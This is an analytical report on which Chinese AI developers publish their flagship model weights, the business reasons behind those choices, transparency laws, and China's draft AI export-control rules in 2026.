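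Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Moonshot also claims that the new architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. That figure depends on how the company measures intelligence, so it needs much more explanation than a parameter count does.

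### What peer review added to DeepSeek-R1

Unlike most technical reports, DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1 went through peer review. DeepSeek posted the paper as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version that September after eight outside experts reviewed it. R1 was probably the first widely used large language model to be peer-reviewed.

In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used, added information about safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human. The published version includes safety tests that compare R1 with other companies' models. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that an additional filtering system improved it.

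The *Nature* version also gave the cost of turning DeepSeek's existing V3 model into R1. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 147,000 chip-hours, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes the cost of training V3, which DeepSeek had put at nearly $6 million, so it understates the cost of building a model like R1 from scratch.

Reviewers also asked about distillation, since some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but said that the web pages used to train V3 might have contained text generated by other companies' models. Peer review can make a company explain itself more fully, but the reviewers could not verify DeepSeek's account without access to the training data.

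The safety section suggests that DeepSeek can provide this kind of information when someone with influence over publication asks. Wan and colleagues collected their information on R1 in May and June 2025, before the *Nature* paper came out, so DeepSeek's low score for risks probably doesn't reflect the additions.

### Training data in open-weight models

Users of open-weight models are also less likely than before to know what data went into them. Yearly figures from Longpre and colleagues show when disclosure fell, based on a sample that covers about half of all Hugging Face downloads.

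| Share of downloads | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In their text, Longpre and colleagues put the last figure for available data at 39%. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models with undisclosed data more often than models with available data.

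Chinese developers can't be responsible for most of this fall, because about two-thirds of it had happened by 2024, before downloads of Chinese models rose sharply. They may have contributed more in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen had 14% of downloads among recent models in the last year of the study. If they had started with no downloads and disclosed no data, their growth alone would have reduced the share with available data from 53.5% to about 46%, which is roughly half of the drop in 2025. This doesn't count copies of their models that other people repackaged.

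People also download different kinds of models now. Text encoders such as Google's BERT, which are small models used to search and classify text, fell from about three-quarters of downloads in 2022 to a third by 2025. Developers can train a small encoder on a few public datasets, but large chatbots need far more text, some of it under copyright. The overall share could therefore fall even if no developer changed its policy.

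Copyright gives companies a strong reason not to disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit. A list of sources would make it easier for other authors and publishers to sue. Disclosing data, unlike disclosing a training method, can expose a company to legal claims as well as competition. This may be why DeepSeek explains its method in detail but says little about its sources.

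### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and the EU has been able to impose penalties since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect.

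Most of the other information does not have to be public. Developers must keep technical documentation on things such as architecture, parameters, training and compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version. Developers of models with what the law calls systemic risk must also assess those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice encourages companies to publish more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed it by the time Wan and colleagues finished their study.

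Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7 × 10^24, is just below this threshold, but it excludes the later training stages, which could easily take the total over. Either way, DeepSeek would have to publish the data summary if it offered the model in the EU.

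California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times the estimate for V4-Pro. Developers must publish a short report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety policies and summarise their risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

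A separate California law, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training data. None of these laws requires a company to publish a model's parameter count or training method.

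## Which Chinese flagship models are open and which are closed

Four of China's seven leading language-model developers currently release the weights of their best general model: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.ai. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu keep theirs closed. As recently as April 2026, most of the seven had closed flagships, and Alibaba has changed its policy twice since then.

### Sixteen releases since September 2025

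The table lists 16 of the best-known general models from these companies. A preview and its finished version count as one model. "By" before a date means that the exact date is uncertain and this is the latest it could be.

| Released | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Closed |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Public |
| By March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Public |
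| By April 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Closed |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | Closed |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | Closed |
| Spring 2026 | GLM-5-Turbo | Z.ai | Closed |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Closed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Public from 27 July |
| By August 2026 | Hy3 | Tencent | Public |
| By August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Public |
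| By August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Public from August |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Public from 12 August |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Public from 4 November |
| 4 November 2026 | Hy4 | Tencent | Public from 20 November |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed |

The list leaves out ByteDance's language models, which are closed, and some open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

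Four of the models went on sale before their weights were available, and their developers later published the weights as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) confirms that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 3 August that Alibaba would publish Qwen3.8-Max's weights the following week. Alibaba published them late on 12 August, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

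Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face on 4 November, 12 days after it began selling access. Tencent promised the weights of Hy4 on 4 November, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布*, and posted them on four sites on 20 November, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. K3.1 Pro would therefore have counted as closed on 1 November, and so would Hy4 on 10 November.

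The evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro is open is less direct. Exame's *Tencent lança novo modelo e diz superar Z.ai e Moonshot* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that release competitive open-weight models, and Transpacifica also describes the company as open. Neither gives a release date for V4 Pro's weights.

Public weights don't always give users everything the developer sells. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max uses the public model but adds several features for commercial use. Tencent released more with Hy4, including the base model from before it was trained to follow instructions and a compressed version that needs less memory, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). Researchers who want to train a model to behave differently usually prefer to start from the base model.

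Licences differ too. Tencent released Hy4 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Companies that sell access to K3.1 Pro and earn more than $20 million a year must also sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. That condition would disqualify the model under the Open Source Initiative's definition even if Moonshot published all its training data.

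### Alibaba's changes of policy

Alibaba has usually sold access to its largest models and given away smaller ones. It offered its top line, Max, only through its own services from the line's start in January 2025 until the summer of 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, Alibaba's first major model without open weights, but earlier Max models were also closed.

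In the spring of 2026 Alibaba extended this policy beyond the Max line. Within three days it launched the image generator Wan2.7-Image, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni and the coding model Qwen3.6-Plus, all without publishing their weights. Chang reports in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* that Alibaba still planned to release smaller open models. The next Max model, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that it topped the ranking of Chinese language models at the time.

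In August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model it has made open. It had been keeping its best models closed while Moonshot and Z.ai competed for the lead among open-weight models. Publishing Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, put Alibaba back in that competition.

Three months later Alibaba closed the Max line again, releasing Qwen4-Max without open weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. Alibaba had also promised smaller open models, but by late November it had given no names, sizes, licence or date for them, according to TecAdmin.

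### Baidu, ByteDance and the video models

Baidu switched from closed to open models in June 2025, when it released ERNIE 4.5 openly, although its chief executive had previously argued for closed models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises a Stanford analysis, attributes the change to competition from strong open models with permissive licences. But Baidu kept the next generation, ERNIE 5.0, closed, according to *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

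ByteDance has been more consistent in keeping its flagship models closed. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that it has always kept its models closed. That is fair for its flagships but a little too strong for its models overall, because the Stanford analysis lists ByteDance among the Chinese companies that openly publish high-performance models.

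Companies close their video models more often than their language models. Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance, and Kling 3.0, from the short-video company Kuaishou, are closed, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba released the weights of its video models Wan 2.1 and 2.2 but withheld those of Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. More than 100 developers backed a post on the code-sharing site GitHub asking whether Alibaba would release Wan 2.5, and Jordamøn found in April that it had not.

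The exception is MiniMax, a Shanghai company that told the state-run Global Times in August that it had opened its video model H3. The other three developers keep their latest video models closed, if their policies have not changed since the spring. The calculations below exclude video models because they are not general models.

### Calculating the closed share

Seven of the 16 releases in the table (44%) are closed. That share mostly reflects Alibaba, which made five of the seven. Five of Alibaba's six releases are closed, compared with two of the ten from the other companies.

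The figure also depends on which models count as flagships. Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5-Turbo are doubtful cases, because Omni specialises in handling several media, Plus is a different line from Max, and Turbo is probably a faster variant of GLM-5. Without them, four of the remaining 13 models (31%) are closed.

Another way to count is to include only each developer's best current model. This adds ByteDance, which the first count misses, and keeps Alibaba's more frequent releases from dominating the result.

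| Developer | Best general model, late November 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | Closed |
| ByteDance | Its current flagship | Closed |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Public |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Public |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Public |

Three out of seven are closed, or 43%. That is almost the same as the 44% from the first count, but only by coincidence. If Alibaba had published Qwen4-Max's weights, the 44% would have fallen to 38% and the 43% to 29%.

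Baidu's entry is the least certain, because it relies on a report from April. If Baidu has since opened its best model, the closed share is two out of seven. The share also depends on which developers are counted. The Stanford analysis also lists MiniMax and StepFun as open publishers. If both still release their best language models openly, adding them lowers the closed share to three out of nine.

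By the same rule, 100% of the leading US developers' flagship models are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through their own services (news.at, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and Google and xAI also keep theirs closed. Meta used to be the exception because it released the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, which is closed.

Before the launch, Chang reported that Meta planned to make open versions of its new proprietary models, possibly with fewer parameters or without some of the later training. Some abilities, such as writing code, might be available only in the closed versions. This plan resembles Alibaba's policy for most of the past two years.

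Counting both countries the same way makes it possible to estimate China's share of closed flagships, which is the third reading of the claim about closed research.

| Date | Closed Chinese flagships | Closed US flagships | China's share of the closed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2026 | 4 or 5 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 44–50% |
| 1 October 2026 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 29% |
| Late November 2026 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 5 | 38% |

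The April row treats Tencent's flagships as closed, based on ChinaTalk's description of their status at the time. It uses a range because GLM-5-Turbo may not have been Z.ai's best model. China's share has fallen since April but risen since October, so the direction of the trend depends on the starting month. Because there are only 12 developers, one decision by Alibaba moved the share by nine percentage points.

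### Why companies open or close their weights

A company that trains a large model has to pay for the chips before it earns anything from the model. If it keeps the weights private, customers must buy access from the company or a partner. If it publishes them, any cloud provider with enough hardware can sell access without having paid for the training, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model.

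Publishing the weights can still be profitable if it attracts enough users. Let g be the factor by which total use grows, k the share of that use that the developer still serves, and r its profit per token compared with what it would have earned from a closed model. Opening the model earns more than closing it when

g × k × r > 1

If releasing a model openly triples its use, but the developer serves only a third of that use and competition halves its profit per token, the developer earns half as much from the model as it would have by keeping it closed (3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2). It then needs to make up the difference elsewhere.

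Alibaba may gain from open models by selling more cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products. On this theory, a free small model serves as advertising. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI-related cloud products more than doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. That is consistent with Wu's argument but doesn't show how many of those customers came through open models.

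Alibaba has also pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years and wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. ChinaTalk doubts that small open models can pay for investment on this scale, although they help Chinese companies win customers abroad.

Chinese companies have less outside money to cover such costs. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, once backed Alibaba with $20 million and has now put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI, according to ChinaTalk. Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai and about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai have since sold shares to the public, and Thorbecke expects their shareholders to push harder for revenue.

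A closed model doesn't necessarily cost more than an open one. Alibaba charges overseas customers $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are public, and $1.50 and $4.50 for the closed Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max is 25% cheaper and uses about 25% fewer parameters for each token, so Alibaba seems to have passed the saving on to customers. Closing the model protected Alibaba from other sellers.

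Very large models have some of this protection even when they are open. Few companies have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most users will still pay someone else to run it. Moonshot's licence requires the larger companies that sell access to the model to negotiate with Moonshot. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, more than Alibaba charges for its closed flagship.

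This approach seems to be working for Moonshot. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* reports that investors recently valued the company at about $50 billion. Its annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August, and it aims to reach an annual rate of $2 billion by the end of 2026. These figures show that a Chinese company can raise money and find paying customers while publishing its best model, but they don't show that Moonshot makes a profit.

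Low training costs also make it easier to give a model away. An unnamed source told CNBC that Moonshot spent about $4.6 million training Kimi K2, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be small for a company with Moonshot's current revenue. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters and probably cost much more to train.

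Companies that are behind have the most to gain from opening their models. They have few customers to lose, and free weights can win them attention that a closed model of the same quality would not. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that closed models are products, whereas open ones create ecosystems of developers and applications. Baidu's release of ERNIE 4.5 and Tencent's release of Hy4 fit this explanation. Tencent said Hy4 was its first model to rank among the strongest open models, but that it was still well behind the best closed ones.

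None of these explanations predicts every company's choice. Scarce capital should affect start-ups most, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot keep their flagship models open, while ByteDance, one of China's richest technology companies, keeps its flagship closed. Tencent and Alibaba both run large cloud businesses but made opposite decisions within four days of each other in November. Meta closed its flagship although it did not expect to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic.

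Security may have influenced Alibaba's decision in November to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba strengthened the model's safeguards after a series of incidents raised concerns about open-weight models and cyberattacks. China had also proposed new export rules in October. But Moonshot and Tencent faced the same concerns and published their weights anyway, after removing offensive cyber material from the training data. Alibaba says it removed similar data from Qwen4-Max, so security alone doesn't convincingly explain its decision.

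### ChinaTalk's case and Thorbecke's reply

In April 2026 ChinaTalk argued that Chinese companies were moving to closed models because they needed to make money. Its main evidence was Alibaba's spring releases and Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo. It argued that the enthusiasm that followed DeepSeek's success in 2025 had faded, and that the government praised open source but was unlikely to spend the billions needed to support it. It added that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the other laboratories' finances. ChinaTalk expected some companies to keep releasing open models, but mainly ones slightly behind the Chinese frontier.

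In a reply the same month, Thorbecke argued that Alibaba was not representative. She accepted that open models don't earn enough to cover their training and that competition was forcing companies to look for revenue. But she thought abandoning openness could do China more harm than good, because free models had spread Chinese technology abroad and helped companies at home learn from one another. She predicted a mix of open and closed releases, and said DeepSeek's next model would be the real test.

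ChinaTalk described the situation in April fairly well. Five of the seven models in the table up to that point are closed. The true proportion of closed models was probably lower, because the table includes few of the open models from that winter, but Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent all had closed flagships.

ChinaTalk's forecast has been less accurate. Seven of the nine models released since then have public weights, and Alibaba made the two closed ones. DeepSeek passed Thorbecke's test with V4. Z.ai, one of ChinaTalk's two main examples, released GLM-5.3 openly. Tencent, which ChinaTalk had listed among the closed companies, has now published the weights of every model in its Hy series.

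The open models also aren't clearly weaker than the best closed one. Alibaba's charts show Qwen4-Max scoring 75.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 75.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line, they show Qwen4-Max scoring 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scoring 67.2. Nobody has independently verified these scores, but Alibaba had no obvious reason to inflate a competitor's. Two coding tests can't settle which model is better overall, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies only give away their second-rate work.

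Thorbecke's forecast was more accurate but much safer, because almost any outcome short of every company closing its models would count as a mixture. Her claim that Alibaba was unrepresentative was riskier, and the later releases support it, because no other company in the table has closed a flagship since April.

ChinaTalk could still be right that companies face pressure to close their models, and wrong only about how quickly they would do it. Alibaba closed its best model again, and Moonshot now demands agreements from companies that sell access to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot may also list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, which would make it answerable to public investors. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 openly after its own listing, so a listing does not by itself force a company to close its models.

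## How China's export rules apply to models and research

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft rules, Announcement 48, that would require a license to export the country's most advanced AI technology. Exemptions would probably let most open-weight releases go ahead. The draft covers training methods and source code as well as finished weights, so it could also affect research papers.

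### The export catalogue

The ministries want to add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China has revised regularly since 2001. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies at all and need a licence, which officials can refuse, to export restricted ones. They can export all other technologies freely but must register the contract, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

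Recent additions to the catalogue have mostly been methods for processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk's (2026) analysis of the draft. But the catalogue already covers some AI, because China added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

Of the 40 proposed additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Six of the AI items would be prohibited and 17 restricted. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's summary, the prohibited items include AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance AI agents for use in such settings,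 and models trained on what Chinese law calls core data.

The restricted items are more varied and include AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and methods for coordinating more than 10,000 AI chips. Systems that recognise voices or translate China's minority languages are also restricted if they perform well enough.

### The tests for a large model

Two of the restricted items matter most for large language models. One covers models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked.

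The other item covers the core technology of a large model that passes any one of three tests:

C ≥ 10^26, or N ≥ 2 × 10^12, or a place in the global top ten

C is the number of operations used in training and N is the number of parameters. Core technology includes a model's weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture, as well as methods that improve training or make the model run faster.

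Press accounts differ on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models that were trained on important data and have at least two trillion parameters, or that rank in the top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats important data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds. Shivam's version agrees with both law firms and ChinaTalk, who worked from the draft's list of technologies.

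On The Straits Times's reading, a company that used no important data could freely export a three-trillion-parameter model as long as it stayed out of the top ten. The draft restricts any model that large. It also restricts small models trained on important data, which could be exported freely on the newspaper's reading.

A company can avoid the important-data item by showing either that the data were legally available to the public or that they made up no more than 0.1% of the data it used. In the second case, it must also show that the data did not substantially improve research on core technologies in the field concerned, that it took the necessary security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could include up to 33 billion tokens of important data.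 Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model that qualifies for this exclusion can still be restricted because of its size, compute or ranking.

No Chinese model seems to have reached the compute threshold of 10^26 operations yet. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. One reason is China's chip shortage. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses few of a model's parameters for each token. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. A model that used all of its two trillion parameters for every token would therefore reach the threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would need about 340 trillion, ten times as many as DeepSeek used.

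The parameter test therefore matters more for now. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, but two, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, are the hosted and downloadable versions of the same model. The others are Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. A developer could avoid this test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, and might lose little performance.

The top-ten test is the hardest to predict. The draft refers to rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, but names none. The rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls worldwide, safety, training efficiency and "others". Five measures and three ranking organisations, for example, would produce up to 150 top-ten places, though the same models would fill many of them. A cheap, fairly weak model could qualify because many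 people use it.

Officials would look at a model's rank at the time of export, according to Akin. A model could therefore be restricted in March but not in June, after newer models had pushed it down the rankings. This could give a developer a reason to wait a few months before publishing its weights.

| Model | Parameters | 10^26 operations | Two trillion parameters | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
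| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | No, by estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | No, by estimate | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No, by estimate | No | Yes |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Unknown | Yes | No |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are large enough to be restricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be restricted only if it ranked in a top-ten list. It might rank in the top ten for training efficiency even if American models took all ten places for overall performance.

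But the weights of all three are already public, and the draft excludes technology that has entered the public domain. Anyone could therefore go on downloading the two models The Straits Times gives as examples of those covered. The exclusion wouldn't apply to what their developers have kept private, such as unpublished training code. Qwen4-Max is a better example of a model the draft would affect, because Alibaba has not released its weights.

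### What counts as an export

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters. The ministry asks whether restricted technology moves out of China. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model and receives answers doesn't obtain the model, so the model hasn't been exported.

Suppose that a company in Hangzhou has an unpublished model with three trillion parameters. The draft would treat its options as follows.

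| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on foreign users' devices | No licence |
| Copies the model to its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Gives a foreign bank the weights to run itself | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |

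Companies would still need to file for an automatic licence, but the ministry says they will be able to export almost as soon as they do. The licence would also be available for joint research using foreign resources, for having chips made abroad, and for work on international standards.

Several of these categories have unclear limits. The ministry has not said how small a "lightweight" model must be. It also gives companies' own clouds as an example of a lower-risk arrangement, so it is unclear how the rules treat other clouds. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon Web Services. It might need an ordinary licence to put an unpublished, restricted model there, because Amazon controls the servers.

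A customer who runs a model's weights under licence has obtained the technology, even though the Chinese company still owns it. The proposed ban on biomedical items works differently, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). It would stop a company from selling ownership of certain gene-therapy platforms abroad, but not from licensing them to foreign users while ownership stayed in China.

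The draft would therefore slightly favour closed models over open ones, even though the ministry says it wants to encourage openness. A company could serve a restricted model from China to foreigners without a licence, but to publish the same model it would need an automatic licence and would have to trust officials to keep granting it. The extra burden may amount to filling in a form.

### Weights and papers that nobody has published yet

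Research already in the public domain is exempt, but every paper and set of weights starts out unpublished. The automatic licence seems to solve this problem for weights. The developer files and then publishes the model, after which the public-domain exclusion applies.

This works only if releasing weights counts as "open source", which the ministry has not defined. Almost no Chinese flagship model would qualify under the Open Source Initiative's definition, because developers don't disclose enough about their training data. The ministry probably means something looser, since Chinese companies and news sites routinely use its word, 开源, for models with public weights, including Tencent's Hy4. Companies would still benefit from a clear definition, especially Moonshot, whose licence sets conditions for some commercial users.

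The automatic licence would also be available only for restricted technologies. If a model were trained on core data, or fell under the prohibited item on malicious code, its developer could not publish it by calling the release open source.

The rules are less clear for papers. Suppose DeepSeek trains a 2.5-trillion-parameter successor to V4 and wants to explain how it kept the training stable, as it did for V4. The method would be part of the new model's core technology. If DeepSeek released the weights, it could presumably publish the explanation under the same automatic licence. If it withheld the weights and published only the paper, it would be less clear whether the automatic licence applied, because the ministry's examples don't mention a first academic publication.

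Submitting a paper to a conference could also count as an export if the paper isn't public yet. Foreign reviewers read NeurIPS submissions in confidence, whereas ICLR's open review makes submissions public much sooner. A cautious company might have its lawyers clear a paper before submitting it to either conference, much as Google DeepMind reviews papers internally.

The size and compute tests would affect few university researchers, since hardly any of them train models with two trillion parameters. Some smaller items could affect them more. For example, the draft restricts systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy and recall, which a small research group might report on a test set. The same system may score 98% on one set of images and 90% on another, so the researchers would have to decide which result counts.

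Collaboration abroad would raise similar questions. A Tsinghua researcher who gives a Stanford coauthor unpublished code for a restricted system has sent technology out of China. The automatic licence for joint research would probably cover this, but the researcher would still have to recognise that she needed a licence. This draft concerns what researchers in China may send abroad, whereas the NeurIPS sanctions dispute was about whose papers a conference could accept.

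### The registration that already applies

Licensing is only proposed, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that were already under way when the announcement came out.

Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, allow someone abroad to use it, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that companies must state the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the export's expected value.

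This suits the sale of a patent to one foreign buyer better than an open release. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face charges nothing and doesn't know who will download them or where. But an open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and the form also asks about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this question may be aimed at open-source releases and at code that companies share within their own group.

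In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the revised catalogue's rule on foreign control, they could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters.

Registration doesn't require the ministry's approval, and companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly registered. If so, that suggests they take the duty seriously, but not that the government has restricted their models or refused them anything.

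ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that introduced registration before the additions were final. It thinks the government wants better data before deciding what to license. That is plausible, because officials would learn from registration which companies send what abroad, and how often. The data would also help them enforce stricter rules later.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by the end of the month. The licences and exemptions are therefore still proposals, and the registration duty continues. Akin warns that it is also unsettled which activities companies must register.

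### Cyber abilities

The draft would restrict AI that finds software vulnerabilities if it meets certain benchmarks, and could prohibit AI that generates malicious code that evades detection. A company that wants to publish its best model would therefore have a reason to limit what the model can do in cyberattacks, especially its ability to write such code.

Several Chinese companies have recently reduced their models' cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson reported that they did so while the proposed export ban was under discussion. Moonshot and Tencent filtered the training data of their autumn models to limit these capabilities, and Alibaba says it did the same for Qwen4-Max.

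The draft probably isn't the only cause. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Existing concerns about open-weight models and cyberattacks also gave companies reason to be careful.

It is also unclear how far removing such material would protect a company from the rule, because a model that is good at ordinary programming can use many of the same skills to find a weakness in a program. The malicious-code item has its own thresholds, so a general model doesn't fall under it merely because it can write some harmful code. But a company that releases weights can't monitor how people use them, so it has to reduce the risk before release.

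### Whether Beijing wants to close its models

One reading of the draft is that Beijing has begun to close off its best models. Companies could previously publish a large model without a licence, but would now need one. The rule would also cover more models each year unless the government raised the thresholds. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai and others to pass two trillion parameters, and Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with between five and ten trillion.

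The ministry described the revision as routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries in which China has a growing advantage.

The other reading is that the government wants a power it may seldom use. The ministry says most AI technology could still leave China freely, and it has offered exemptions for almost every way Chinese companies currently reach foreign users. The government would have little reason to promise automatic licences for open releases if it intended to stop them. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to Beijing, argues that China wants to protect its most valuable technology and gain leverage against American chip restrictions, while staying open to normal cooperation.

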